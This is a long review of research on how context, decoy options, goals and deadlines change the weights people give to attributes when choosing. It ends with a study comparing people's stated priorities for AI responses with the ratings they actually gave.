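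Later work suggests that the attraction effect is real but limited. In *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 2,293 people on six kinds of consumer goods and found a robust effect. Its strength depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphs. This is compatible with Frederick and colleagues' findings, because a graph still shows the exact level of every attribute, unlike a photograph or a sip of Kool-Aid.

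The decoy effect seems to be tiny in shops. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (Devine, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) reports a change in preference of roughly 1%, based on 3.6 million wine purchases at a British grocery chain. The researchers had to infer which wines each shopper could have bought from what other customers bought at the same store that day, and they measured quality by ratings from a wine app. A 1% shift may matter to a retailer, but it would hardly help a model predict one person's next purchase.

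A meta-analysis of 23 papers, *Where are the context effects?*, found that the attraction, compromise and similarity effects all reliably changed the relative shares of the original options. The attraction and compromise effects only weakly raised an option's absolute share. Such increases, which violate regularity, are the strongest evidence against steady weights, but they are also the least dependable of the findings.

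### Learning the pattern from choices

Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, built a model that learns how the options on offer change the weights. In their linear context logit, the weights for a choice set C are

w(C) = θ + A·x̄(C)

where θ is a vector of base weights, x̄(C) is the average of the options' features, and A is a matrix. Each entry of A tells how much a higher average on one feature raises or lowers the weight on another, or on the same one. The probability of choosing option i is then

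P(i from C) = exp(w(C)·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(w(C)·xⱼ)

with the sum running over every option in the set. If A is zero, this is the ordinary multinomial logit. Tomlinson and Benson give the example of a diner who cares more about the wine list when the restaurants on offer are expensive and more about fast service when they are cheap.

The model can reverse the preference between the thorough and brief answers from earlier sections. Suppose the weight on thoroughness stays at 0.7, while the weight on brevity equals the average brevity of the answers on the screen. In the formula, θ is then (0.7, 0) and A has a single 1, in the entry linking brevity to itself. The decoy is a rambling answer that is both less thorough and longer than the thorough one. With the consistency factor β at 10, as before, the choices come out like this:

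| | Thoroughness | Brevity | Share without the rambling answer | Share with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough answer | 0.9 | 0.2 | 41% | 63% |
| Brief answer | 0.4 | 0.9 | 59% | 31% |
| Rambling answer | 0.6 | 0.1 | | 5% |

With two answers, average brevity is 0.55, and the brief answer leads by 0.775 to 0.74. Adding the rambling answer lowers the average to 0.40. Brevity then counts for less, and the thorough answer leads by 0.71 to 0.64. An answer that hardly anyone picks has increased the thorough answer's share, which violates regularity.

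The model cannot reproduce the compromise effect in the calculator data. The calculators in each group were evenly spaced on both attributes, so for any set of weights the middle one's utility is halfway between those of the other two. Its probability is therefore the geometric mean of theirs, which can't exceed a third, even after averaging over people with different weights. But in group 2, people chose the middle calculator 45% of the time. Rescaling the features might help, for instance by making each extra function count for less than the last. Tomlinson and Benson acknowledge that effects like this depend on relations among several options, which their model doesn't represent.

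They tested it on seven sets of choices from surveys and hotel bookings, and on 13 social networks, where the choice is whom to connect with. Their measure of prediction is where the option a person actually chose comes in the model's ranking, from 0 for the top to 1 for the bottom. Four of the results were:

| Data | Number of choices | Multinomial logit | Linear context logit |
|---|---|---|---|
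| Hotel bookings on Expedia | 276,593 | 0.386 | 0.380 |
| Survey on alternative-fuel cars | 4,654 | 0.294 | 0.266 |
| Sushi preferences | 5,000 | 0.273 | 0.274 |
| Trust links between Bitcoin users | 12,750 | 0.189 | 0.144 |

The model predicted new choices significantly better in only two of the seven survey and booking datasets, hotels and cars, and even these gains may not come from people changing their weights. The car survey showed people vehicles similar to the one they planned to buy. Those who saw more trucks were keener on trucks, but presumably they had been keen to begin with. Expedia's hotel search results may also reflect what each user already wanted. The sushi data avoid this problem because each person saw a random selection. People with oilier selections were more averse to oily sushi, which is good evidence of a real context effect, but allowing for such effects did not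 improve predictions for sushi at all.

The strength of the linear context logit is that a researcher can read an entry of A, test whether it differs from zero and design an experiment around it. For example, Expedia users seemed more willing to pay a high price when many hotels on the page were on promotion, and a trial with randomly assigned promotions could show whether the promotions caused this.

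### Choices between gambles

With enough data, a model can learn effects more complicated than linear ones. For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in the largest previous dataset. They trained neural networks with different restrictions on combining payoffs and probabilities, and checked how often each predicted the option most people preferred.

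A network that had to use the expected-utility formula, but could learn how much each sum of money was worth to people, was right for 81.4% of the problems. Letting it also learn how people distort probabilities raised this to 82.3%. A more flexible network, which could value each gamble by any rule that didn't depend on the other gamble, did better still. The largest improvement came from letting a network take in both gambles at once, which raised the figure to 84.8%.

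Such a network is hard to interpret, so the researchers looked for a simpler model that did nearly as well. They settled on one that reached 84.2%. It blends two ways of valuing money and two ways of treating probability, in proportions that depend on both gambles. One of its two curves for money gives losses extra weight, and the best predictors of when that curve applies are the largest and smallest payoffs and how much the payoffs vary. The model therefore describes when people become more sensitive to losses, but it doesn't explain why. It also has a separate rule for pairs in which every outcome of one gamble beats every outcome of the other.

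This is strong evidence that people do not value each gamble in isolation. Every problem had just two gambles, so this was not a test of the attraction, compromise or similarity effects, which involve adding a third option. The flexible networks also needed a lot of data to outperform theories devised by psychologists and economists. On datasets as small as those of earlier studies, the theories predicted choices better.

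### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues took Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose language model, and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments containing more than 10 million human choices. The resulting model, Centaur, takes the text of an experiment as input and predicts what the participant will do next. Because the text can include every option on offer and everything the participant saw earlier, Centaur could in principle learn both decoy effects and the influence of past exchange rates. It performed remarkably well on its creators' benchmark for predicting human behaviour, according to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), and its internal representations became more aligned with human behaviour during training.

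Binz and colleagues see Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, and critics have mostly attacked that claim. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without proposing a mechanism of thought, and that it would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, even data unrelated to people. The LAPITHS paper (2026) questions whether matching people's choices is evidence that a model thinks as they do, and *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) disputes that such a model is general across domains.

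The objection matters less if the aim is only to predict choices. But suppose Centaur correctly predicted that adding a weak third option would make people switch to a cheaper beer. Researchers couldn't tell from the prediction whether people had started to care less about quality or had picked the cheaper beer because it was easy to see that it was better than the third option. To find out, they would have to vary the third option in experiments on Centaur, much as they do with people. Even then, they would learn only how Centaur arrives at its predictions, and people might arrive at the same choices in another way.

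## How current goals change attribute weights

A diner may care about calories when choosing dessert on an ordinary day and ignore them on a birthday, even if the menu is the same. Psychologists have studied such shifts by assigning people a goal and measuring how their choices change, and by giving people two goals at once and recording how they divide their time.

### How a choice builds up over time

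Much of the work on assigned goals relies on the drift-diffusion model, which treats a choice as a process that takes time. The person doesn't compute two utilities and compare them once, but takes in a stream of noisy impressions and keeps a running total of the evidence for one option over the other. Hutcherson and Tusche (2022), in *Evidence accumulation, not ‘self-control’, explains dorsolateral prefrontal activation during normative choice*, use a version in which the total at step t is

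E(t) = E(t − 1) + Σ wₖ(xₖ − yₖ) + C + ε(t)

Here xₖ and yₖ are the two options' scores on attribute k, wₖ is the attribute's weight, C is a constant bias towards one option, and ε(t) is random noise. The person chooses the first option when the accumulated evidence reaches an upper threshold B, and the second when it reaches −B. The response time is the time spent accumulating evidence plus a fixed time for seeing the options and pressing a button.

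Suppose an ice-cream sundae is 2 points tastier than an apple, and the apple is 2 points healthier. Hutcherson and Tusche ran some of their simulations with a weight of 0.05 on taste, 0.02 on health, and decision thresholds at 0.15 and −0.15. Each step then adds 0.05 × 2 − 0.02 × 2 = 0.06 to a running total. Without noise, the total goes 0.06, 0.12, 0.18, and the person takes the sundae at the third step, when the total passes 0.15. With the weights swapped, each step subtracts 0.06, and the person takes the apple at the third step. Noise randomly changes how much the total moves at each step, so the same person sometimes chooses the other food, especially when the weighted taste and health differences nearly cancel out.

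This is closely related to the Bradley-Terry rule. If the thresholds stay fixed, C is zero and the steps are small, the chance of choosing the first option is a logistic function of the difference in utility, with β equal to 2B/σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise. So a cautious person with a high threshold and a person with large weights both look more consistent. An observer can't tell them apart from their choices alone, but the cautious person takes longer.

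### Assigned goals

*Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations* (Tusche and Hutcherson, 2018) measured how goals change attribute weights by having people choose foods in a brain scanner. Participants first rated 200 foods for taste and health. They then saw 90 of them one at a time and had four seconds to choose between eating that food and a default food they had rated as neutral on both. Each food appeared three times, under instructions to respond naturally, to focus on health or to focus on taste. The researchers also told participants to follow their own preferences throughout. Participants were asked to come hungry, and one randomly drawn trial determined what they ate before they left.

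These are the averages for 36 people, with the fitted weights in thousandths:

| Instruction | Healthy choices | Weight on taste | Weight on health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond naturally | 44% | 16.3 | −0.3 |
| Focus on taste | 42% | 16.7 | −1.9 |
| Focus on health | 79% | 4.4 | 12.1 |

The instruction to focus on health raised the weight on health and cut the weight on taste by almost three-quarters. If a food is one point tastier and one point less healthy than the default, each step adds 16.3 + 0.3 = 16.6 in favour of eating it under the natural weights, but 4.4 − 12.1 = −7.7 under the health weights, so the preference reverses. The instruction to focus on taste had little effect, presumably because people were already choosing by taste.

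In an earlier session, 49 people, including these 36, divided money with an anonymous partner. The default was $20 each, and every proposal gave one person more than $20 and the other $20 or less. The instructions were to respond naturally, to do the right thing, or to think about the partner's feelings.

| Instruction | Generous choices | Weight on own money | Weight on partner's money | Weight on fairness |
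|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond naturally | 29% | 8.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Focus on ethics | 50% | 7.0 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Focus on partner | 67% | 3.7 | 5.9 | 2.9 |

Both new goals made people more generous, but they changed the weights differently. Thinking about the partner more than halved the weight on a person's own money. Thinking about ethics reduced that weight only slightly, but more than tripled the weight on fairness, meaning a small gap between the two payoffs. Counting only generous choices would hide this difference and make the ethics goal look like a weaker version of the partner goal. The two goals can even favour opposite choices. Suppose a proposal gives the participant $15 and the partner $40. Compared with the default, the participant loses $5, the partner gains $20 and the gap between them grows to $25. The average weights for the partner goal favour accepting (−18.5 + 118 −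 72.5 = 27), while those for the ethics goal favour refusing (−35 + 94 − 155 = −96).

People differed a good deal in how far they shifted. Those whose food choices became much healthier under the health instruction also tended to become much more generous when thinking about the partner (a correlation of 0.52), even though the two sessions were on average 16 months apart. Without instructions, how healthily people chose was unrelated to how generously they chose. A model that applied the average shift to everyone would therefore make fairly predictable errors about particular people.

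Participants may have been doing what they thought the experimenter wanted. Tusche and Hutcherson can't rule this out, though people who said they were more motivated to follow the instructions didn't shift more. The experiment is good evidence that people can change their weights a lot when asked, but weaker evidence about how much their own goals change those weights on a normal day.

However, weights also shift without instruction. *Hunger shifts attention and attribute weighting in dietary choice* (2025) compares food choices in hungry and sated people and reports that taste outweighed health in both states, by more when people were hungry. Hungry people also looked more at tasty foods and at information about taste, which partly explained hunger's effect on their choices.

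### Changes that look like changes in weight

A new goal can also change parts of the model other than the attribute weights. HajiHosseini and Hutcherson (2021), in *Alpha oscillations and event-related potentials reflect distinct dynamics of attribute construction*, asked 50 people to choose foods naturally, to focus on healthy eating, or to reduce their desire for food in general. The last two instructions lowered the weight on taste to a similar extent, but trying to desire food less also lowered the value of every food by the same amount, regardless of its taste or healthiness. Both instructions also raised the threshold, the amount of evidence people needed before deciding. A model with only attribute weights would have to represent all of these effects as changes in the weights.

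Timing can have the same effect. Maier, Raja Beharelle and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable mechanisms govern when and how strongly reward attributes affect decisions*, separate how strongly an attribute counts from when it begins to count. Suppose taste and health both have a weight of 0.05 in the sundae example. They cancel out, so either choice is equally likely. But if health begins to count only after two steps, taste adds 0.10 at each of them, and the total passes 0.15 before health has any effect. Fitting a model in which both attributes start together would then give taste the greater weight. This delay seems to occur in practice. In the first sessions of the experiment in *Healthy decisions in the cued-attribute food choice paradigm have high test-retest reliability*, people choosing naturally tended to take taste into account before health.

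Someone who gives health little weight may need a reason to care about it, while someone who thinks of it too late when choosing may only need a reminder or a few more seconds.

### Choosing the best and choosing the worst

A goal can also turn a reason for picking something into a reason against it. Earlier studies had found that people choose faster when all the options are attractive, and researchers usually attributed this to the prospect of reward. But participants in those studies always had to pick the option they liked best, so the most rewarding option was also the one that best fitted the task. *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* (Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav, 2019) separated reward from fit with the task. Participants rated consumer goods one by one and then saw them in sets of four. In some blocks they picked the item they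 liked best, and in others the item they liked least.

In two studies of 30 people each, those picking the best item chose faster when the set was attractive, as usual. When they were picking the worst, the effect reversed and was about as strong. After the researchers accounted for how well the items fitted the task, the attractiveness of the set had no detectable effect on speed. The result held in a follow-up study in which people stood to receive one of the products.

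In the drift-diffusion formula, asking for the worst item instead of the best amounts to multiplying every weight by −1. Frömer and colleagues used a related model in which the options compete as evidence for them builds up. The model reproduced choices of both the best and the worst item when its input was how well each item fitted the task, but only choices of the best when its input was how much people liked each item.

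People still noticed what they liked. In the second study, which scanned people's brains, activity in regions associated with value tracked how well items fit the task, but it also rose with the overall attractiveness of the set, whichever item people were looking for.

These results fit poorly with Shafir's idea that strengths weigh more in choosing and weaknesses more in rejecting. A bigger gap between the right item and the others improved accuracy by about the same amount in both tasks, as if people were using one set of ratings in opposite directions. This isn't a direct test, because each product had a single overall rating, and the weights on its separate attributes could have changed without being detected. In practice, a shopping assistant that took quick responses as a sign of strong liking would get things backwards whenever the user was deciding what to discard.

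### Whether self-control is more than a change of weights

In brain scans, part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, is often more active when people make healthy or generous choices. Many researchers have interpreted this as a sign of restraint. On this view, a dieter who turns down a sundae wanted it but held back.

Hutcherson and Tusche offer a simpler explanation. In the drift-diffusion model, when two attributes conflict, choosing against the more heavily weighted one tends to take longer and involve more accumulated evidence. The harder choice is therefore usually the apple when taste has more weight and the sundae when health does. The two explanations predict different brain activity in someone who has just been thinking about health. If the region restrains desire, it should be especially active when that person chooses the apple. If its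 activity tracks accumulated evidence, the extra activity for the apple should shrink, or even occur for the sundae instead.

They tested this on brain scans from several earlier experiments, including both 2018 tasks. When people responded naturally, the region was more active for generous choices than selfish ones, and for healthy choices than unhealthy ones. When people focused on ethics, on the partner or on health, the difference disappeared or even reversed slightly. The change from the natural condition was significant for all three goals.

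The effort that people feel when they resist temptation may come from weights that still favour the temptation. A dieter who has given health enough weight doesn't need a second mechanism to resist a sundae. The evidence covers only one part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, though, and Hutcherson and Tusche suspect that an area further forward may change the weights. Some of the model's predictions also failed. For instance, when one food was both tastier and healthier, choosing the other one should have produced clearly more activity, but it didn't.

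More importantly, the model doesn't explain where the new weights come from. In these experiments, they came from a line of text on a screen. A dieter at home has to find another way to give health more weight, usually while attending to several other things.

### Dividing time between two goals

Schmidt and DeShon (2007) had people make class schedules for students at two fictitious colleges. The aim was to clear both colleges' queues before time ran out, but people could work on only one schedule at a time, and new students kept joining both queues. People mostly worked on the longer queue at first, then switched to the shorter one as the deadline approached.

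Vancouver, Weinhardt and Schmidt (2010), in *A Formal, Computational Theory of Multiple-Goal Pursuit*, built a model that reproduced this reversal. It assumes that people work on whichever goal currently has the stronger pull. Ballard, Vancouver and Neal, in *On the pursuit of multiple goals with different deadlines*, set out its later form. The pull of goal k at time t, which they call its expected utility, is

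Uₖ(t) = Vₖ(t) × Eₖ(t)

The first factor, Vₖ(t) = κₖdₖ(t), is the value of working on the goal now. It is the distance still to cover, dₖ, multiplied by the goal's importance, κₖ. The second factor is the person's expectation of success:

Eₖ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ[TAₖ(t) − TRₖ(t)]))

TAₖ is the time available and TRₖ is the time required, which is the distance multiplied by the time the person thinks each unit of distance takes. The constant γ is the person's sensitivity to the difference between TAₖ and TRₖ. In the 2010 version, the expectation of success was zero for someone with exactly enough time. A 2016 revision introduced the S-shaped curve, which raises this to 50%.

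Suppose 12 students are waiting at one college and 6 at the other, each schedule takes a minute, and both colleges have an importance of 1. Let γ be 0.5, and let new students arrive just fast enough to keep the queues at those lengths.

| Minutes left | Expected success, queue of 12 | Pull | Expected success, queue of 6 | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.98 | 11.8 | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 0.95 | 5.7 |
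| 8 | 0.12 | 1.4 | 0.73 | 4.4 |

With plenty of time, both queues look manageable, and the person favors the longer one because it has more left to do. The person switches with just under 12 minutes left, when the longer queue begins to look hopeless. Doubling the importance of the first college delays the switch until about 9.4 minutes before the deadline.

In the weighted sum, distance is the feature and κE is its weight. For the longer queue, that weight drops from 0.98 to 0.12, while the importance of the goal stays at 1. The weight drops because the person stops believing they can finish, though an observer might conclude that they no longer care about the first college.

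The model predicted poorly when goals had different deadlines. A later deadline leaves more time, which raises the expectation of success, so the model predicts that people will favour the goal that is due later. Ballard, Vancouver and Neal tested this with a farming game. Players tried to grow two crops to a target height but could water only one each week, which made it grow by about 6 cm. In the first of four experiments, 48 students made more than 40,000 relevant decisions. When a crop was close to its target, they gave it less priority the later it was due, contrary to the model. A later deadline slightly raised a crop's priority only when the crop had 150 cm left to grow. That exception makes sense, because growing 150 cm takes about 25 weeks of watering and the shortest season was 10 weeks.

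The version that best fitted all four experiments replaces distance with time pressure, the ratio of time required to time available, and discounts goals that are due later:

Uₖ = κₖ(TRₖ/TAₖ) × Eₖ / (1 + Γ × TAₖ)

where Γ is the strength of the discounting. Take a crop that needs 30 cm in 10 weeks and another that needs 90 cm in 30 weeks. They require 5 and 15 weeks of watering, so the time pressure is 0.5 for both. With γ at 0.3, Γ at 0.1 and equal importance, the pulls are 0.20 for the crop due sooner and 0.12 for the other. The older formula gives 25 and 89, and picks the wrong crop.

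The revised formula has limits too. In *Building momentum* (Aenugu and O'Doherty, 2025), people had to keep selecting a goal until they reached a set target. They stuck too readily with goals on which they had already made progress, even when another goal was more likely to succeed. Progress weakens a goal's pull in the distance formula but strengthened it in this experiment. The tasks reward different things, which may explain the conflict, but a model fitted to one could easily fail on the other. *A General Architecture for Modeling the Dynamics of Goal-Directed Motivation and Decision-Making* (Ballard, Neal and colleagues, 2022) presents a more general model, in which motivation varies in three ways as people pursue a goal. According to *Modelling the Dynamics of Goal-Directed Motivation and Decision Making*, these depend on the distance left, the time left and the rate of progress now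 required.

### Where the importance of a goal comes from

In all these formulas, people compare where they are with where they want to be and work on the goal with the strongest pull. This reduces the distance or time pressure that made the pull strong. The researcher supplies importance, κ, as a constant.

Some work tries to explain what sets it. *The Development and Validation of a Hierarchical Multiple-Goal Pursuit Model* (2019) places immediate goals in a hierarchy, where values and identities can influence which ones a person pursues. On that view, someone who sees themselves as a good parent might leave a report unfinished to get to a school play, however close the deadline. In a diary study and two experiments, Louro, Pieters and Zeelenberg (2007, *Dynamics of multiple-goal pursuit*) found that feelings about earlier progress also help determine whether people try harder, coast, give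 up or turn to another goal. Those feelings work partly by changing how likely success seems, so they affect E and perhaps κ.

People can also decide to put one goal ahead of another, but doing so doesn't always make them feel better. In *Managing conflicting goals through prioritization?*, Freund and Tomasik (2021) gave 185 adults a sorting task and a word puzzle to do at the same time, in five rounds of four minutes each. The instructions stressed trying to solve both. Freund and Tomasik expected older people to prioritise more, since age limits energy and time, and expected prioritising to ease the conflict.

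Older adults showed a larger gap between their performance on the two tasks than younger adults did. But they didn't divide their time more unevenly, and these two measures of prioritising were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.18). Some older participants may simply have found one task harder, although the researchers had adjusted the difficulty for each age group. People with a larger performance gap also felt worse and less in control, and saw more conflict between the tasks.

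A second study, with 117 people, used the same tasks but put less stress on solving both. Prioritising was no longer associated with a stronger sense of conflict. A third, in which 721 people considered hypothetical versions of the two instructions, supported the idea that the strictness of the instruction made the difference. Lowering the importance of a goal seems to be a reasonable way to resolve a conflict when the person is free to do so, but it feels like failing when someone else has declared both goals essential. An assistant that sees a person neglect a task would need to know which of these situations they are in before concluding that the task doesn't matter.

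### Comparing people's priorities with the best possible ones

Observed priorities would be a good guide to importance if people always did what best served their goals. *Departures From Optimality When Pursuing Multiple Approach or Avoidance Goals* (Ballard, Yeo and colleagues, 2016) tested whether they do. Twenty people tried to reach 10 blue points and 10 green points within a fixed number of decisions. Each decision favoured one colour, with an 80% chance of gaining a point in that colour and a separate 20% chance of gaining one in the other. The players knew these odds. In a second version, they began with more than 10 points of each colour and had to avoid dropping to 9. Meeting a goal earned them 3 pence in the first version and saved them from losing 3 pence in the second.

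The researchers worked out the best decision by dynamic programming, which starts at the end and works backwards. Every final position has a value, the number of goals achieved. The value of an earlier position is that of the best action available there:

value of a position = the highest, over the possible actions, of Σ (chance of each next position × its value)

Suppose a player needs one more blue point and two more green ones. With one decision left, the player can't reach the green goal, so working on blue achieves 0.8 goals on average and working on green only 0.2. With two decisions left, the two actions are equal, at about 1.10 goals. With three left, working on green is slightly better, at 1.65 goals compared with 1.61. Working on the goal that is further behind becomes more worthwhile when there is more time left.

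The two options that tie with two decisions left differ in risk. If the player works on blue and gains only a blue point, one goal is safe and the other is lost. If the player works on green and gains only a green point, each colour needs one more point, and the last decision may bring both goals or neither. According to prospect theory, people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. Ballard and colleagues therefore expected players to favour the safer, leading goal too often when gaining points, and the lagging goal too often when avoiding losses.

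The results showed this pattern across about 28,000 decisions. When players were gaining points, they worked on the lagging goal around 45% of the time, less than the best strategy required. When they were avoiding losses, they did so around 65% of the time, slightly more than it required. The first bias was much larger. With only 20 players and such small stakes, the exact sizes don't mean much.

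Thus, describing a goal as something to reach or something to avoid losing changes what people work on, even when success requires the same final score. Ballard and colleagues list several possible reasons. People may treat avoidance goals as more important, which would be a change in κ. They may misjudge their chances of achieving both goals, which would be a change in E. They may care less about a second success, or a second failure, than about the first. Or they may perceive the passing of time differently. The data don't show which explanation is correct, and only the first involves a change in how much a goal matters.

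### Goals as thresholds

In all the models so far, one attribute can make up for another. For example, enough taste makes up for poor health, and enough distance makes up for low importance. *Individuals' Decisions in the Presence of Multiple Goals* (Dellaert, Swait and colleagues, 2017) argues that people often decide first what role each goal will play. A goal can be an objective, which the person pursues as far as possible, or a threshold, which an option only has to meet. It can also be inactive, in which case it doesn't affect the choice.

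One example is someone buying a dessert who wants something tasty but doesn't want to gain weight. The person might set a minimum for each goal and buy tropical fruit. On a special evening, the same person might think only about taste and buy a brownie mousse.

The special evening is easy to describe with weights, since an inactive goal is one with a weight of zero. The thresholds are harder. Suppose the shop also sells a diet jelly, and the desserts have these scores out of 10:

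| | Tastiness | Lightness |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical fruit | 5 | 5 |
| Brownie mousse | 9 | 2 |
| Diet jelly | 2 | 9 |

A shopper who insists on at least 4 for each goal has to buy the fruit, but no weighted sum of these scores ranks the fruit first. If the weights add up to 1, the fruit always scores 5. The mousse and the jelly both score 5.5 with equal weights, and any other weights raise one of them further. A learner that models only weights would have to treat the purchase as random, however often the shopper bought fruit.

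The two kinds of shopper also respond differently to improvements. If the mousse became tastier, a shopper with a minimum for lightness still wouldn't buy it. If its lightness rose from 2 to 4, it would meet the minimum, and a shopper who then chose the tastiest qualifying dessert would buy it. A company or health service that wanted to change what people buy would need to know which kind of shopper it had.

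A defender of weights could put the scores on a different scale, but that scale would have to change with the shopper's goal, which is a larger change than new weights. If each dessert gets 1 point for every goal on which it reaches 4, and 0 otherwise, the fruit scores 2 and the others score 1, so an ordinary sum picks the fruit, as it should on the ordinary evening. On the special evening, the shopper wants the tastier of the fruit and the mousse, but both get 1 point for taste.

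Dellaert and colleagues also distinguish a person's goal from how they judge an option against it. Tastiness may depend on a mixture of sugar, fat and flavouring. For someone who can't tolerate gluten, whether a dessert is healthy may depend only on whether it contains wheat. The weight a shopper gives to wheat could therefore change because they have a new goal, or because they have the same goal but have learned something about their health.

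If the favourite option turns out to be too expensive, the shopper may lower a minimum, drop a goal or change how much one goal counts relative to another. People therefore also adjust the importance of their goals to what is for sale. Dellaert and colleagues admit that such models are at an early stage and that their advantages are not yet firmly established.

Even a model that allowed for thresholds would need options on both sides of them to locate them. If every dessert in the shop falls within a dieter's strict limit, the dieter will buy the same thing as a shopper who has forgotten about the diet.

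## What people say matters and what they reward in AI responses

Many AI assistants invite users to describe what they want, such as accuracy, safety or brevity. Reward models instead learn from how people rate and choose between particular responses. The two kinds of evidence agree only if people reward what they say matters. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* using PRISM, a public dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues collected in late 2023.

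The 1,500 people in PRISM first used sliders from 0 to 100 to show how important it was that an AI model's responses be factual, safe, creative and so on. Most of them then held several conversations, some on any subject they liked, some about their values and some about a controversial topic. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the person rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", stored as a number from 1 to 100. After each conversation, people judged their highest-rated answer on seven of the survey's attributes and said how much each had counted in their choice. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people.

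On the sliders, helpfulness averaged 90 and factuality 89, while reflecting the person's own values averaged 54. Because many answers clustered near the top, the main analysis used relative priorities, or how far each of a person's seven answers was above or below their own average.

### What the ratings rewarded

The researchers computed twelve features from the text of each answer. Seven were proxies for the attributes in the survey, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety. The other five were things the survey never asked about: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases that praise or validate the user, and refusals or disclaimers such as "as an AI". They then fitted the equation

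rating = α_c + Σ βₖxₖ + μ_m + π_p + error

where xₖ is the answer's score on feature k and βₖ is the weight on it. The constant α_c belongs to the conversation. It absorbs anything that raises or lowers all the ratings together, such as a generous rater or an easy question, so the weights depend only on differences between answers to the same message. The terms μ_m and π_p allow for the model that wrote the answer and its position on the screen.

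Length had the largest weight. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others got 5.56 more points, compared with 3.69 for relevance to the prompt, 1.93 for lists and headings, and 1.58 for coherence. Refusals and disclaimers lowered ratings by 2.14 points, and cautionary phrases made almost no difference (0.05). These effects are modest, given that the ratings in a typical conversation spanned 52 points. The model and screen position explained 19.5% of the variation within conversations, and adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%.

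Longer answers may also be better in ways the features missed, so the weight on length doesn't prove that people like length for its own sake. The weight fell to 1.84 in later turns, where people compared two answers from the same model, but remained clearly positive. The range of lengths was also narrow. The models were told to stay under 50 words, as Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in the follow-up study *PRISM-X*. A preference for 70 words over 40 is weak evidence that people would prefer 700 to 400.

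The weights changed with the request. The length weight rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of prompt length, and was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones. On controversial topics, people also penalised refusals less and gave relevance less weight. In the notation of the first section, these are weights of the form wₖ(c). But length is a feature, and people may reward it for different attributes in different conversations. They judged longer answers more informative and thought they covered more viewpoints. On a controversial question, they may have been rewarding the extra viewpoints.

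### Three ways to measure an attribute

To test whether stated priorities matched the ratings, Chen and colleagues let each person's weight on an attribute depend on how important that person had said it was:

weight of person i on attribute k = βₖ + γₖSᵢₖ

Here S is the relative priority in standard deviations. If someone's seven answers average 78, with a standard deviation of 12, and they give safety a 90, their S for safety is 1. If γ is positive, people who say an attribute matters more also reward it more.

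With the text proxies, the average γ was 0.09, with a standard error of 0.08, so there was no clear sign of a match. The researchers then compared the proxies with two other measures of the same attributes. The first was a composite of all twelve text features, weighted by how well they predicted what people perceived. For factuality, for example, the composite could use an answer's length as well as its numbers and names. The second ignored the text and used other people's average judgement of the model that wrote the answer, such as how factual they had found its answers. To keep this measure independent, the researchers built it from one half of the participants and tested it on the other. They also removed the part of each judgement that the judge's own priorities predicted, in case people who care about safety, for example, tend to see more of it in any answer.

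The average γ was 0.08 for proxies, 0.42 for composites and 0.93 for other people's perceptions. When all three measures competed in one model, the values of γ were:

| Attribute | Text proxy | γ, proxy | γ, composite | γ, others' perceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects my values | Similarity to the person's self-description | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Creativity | Varied vocabulary | −0.07 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
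| Good writing | No cut-off endings, repetition or invented dialogue | −0.20 | 0.28 | 1.43 |
| Factuality | Numbers and capitalised words | −0.36 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Several viewpoints | Phrases such as "on the other hand" | −0.19 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| Safety | Cautionary phrases | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Helpfulness | Similarity to the prompt | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.50 |
| Average | | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.85 |

People who said safety mattered to them therefore didn't favour answers full of warnings, but they did favour models that other people found safe. Two checks suggest that people with strong priorities weren't simply choosing models that were good overall. In one, the average γ was still positive, at 0.29, after the researchers removed each model's overall perceived quality. In the other, it fell to −0.06 when they paired each priority with judgements about a different attribute. The checks mattered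 because the models people found safe were also the ones they found helpful and well written, with an average correlation of 0.92 across models between the seven sets of judgements.

### Four explanations

Chen and colleagues considered four reasons why stated priorities might fail to match ratings. They can all be partly true.

One possible explanation for the weak match is poor self-insight. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little access to the causes of their judgements, and explain them with whatever theory seems plausible. But this can't fully explain the result, because the match wasn't weak under every measure. People also seemed to have some insight into how length affected their judgements. They could write comments after each conversation, and those whose comments on other conversations more often asked for shorter answers gave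 length less weight. This held even when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. Relative priorities on the seven sliders did not predict the length weight. The program that detected requests for shorter answers caught only about a fifth of them, and about a quarter of those it flagged were false alarms, so the strength of the link between these requests and the length weight is uncertain.

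The reasons people gave for particular choices fit this pattern. People who said they chose an answer for its factuality usually judged it to be factual, but the answers they chose were hardly more likely to be longer or to contain numbers and names. The match between reasons and judgements is weak evidence that people understood their own choices, because they gave both after the conversation and may have made them agree.

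Mismatched measures are a better explanation. Of the seven proxies, only coherence and phrases that signal several viewpoints clearly tracked the perceptions they were meant to capture. Cautionary phrases had almost no relation to how safe people found an answer, which makes sense because a warning doesn't make the answer to a harmless question safer. A person could therefore reward safety consistently without giving extra weight to cautionary phrases.

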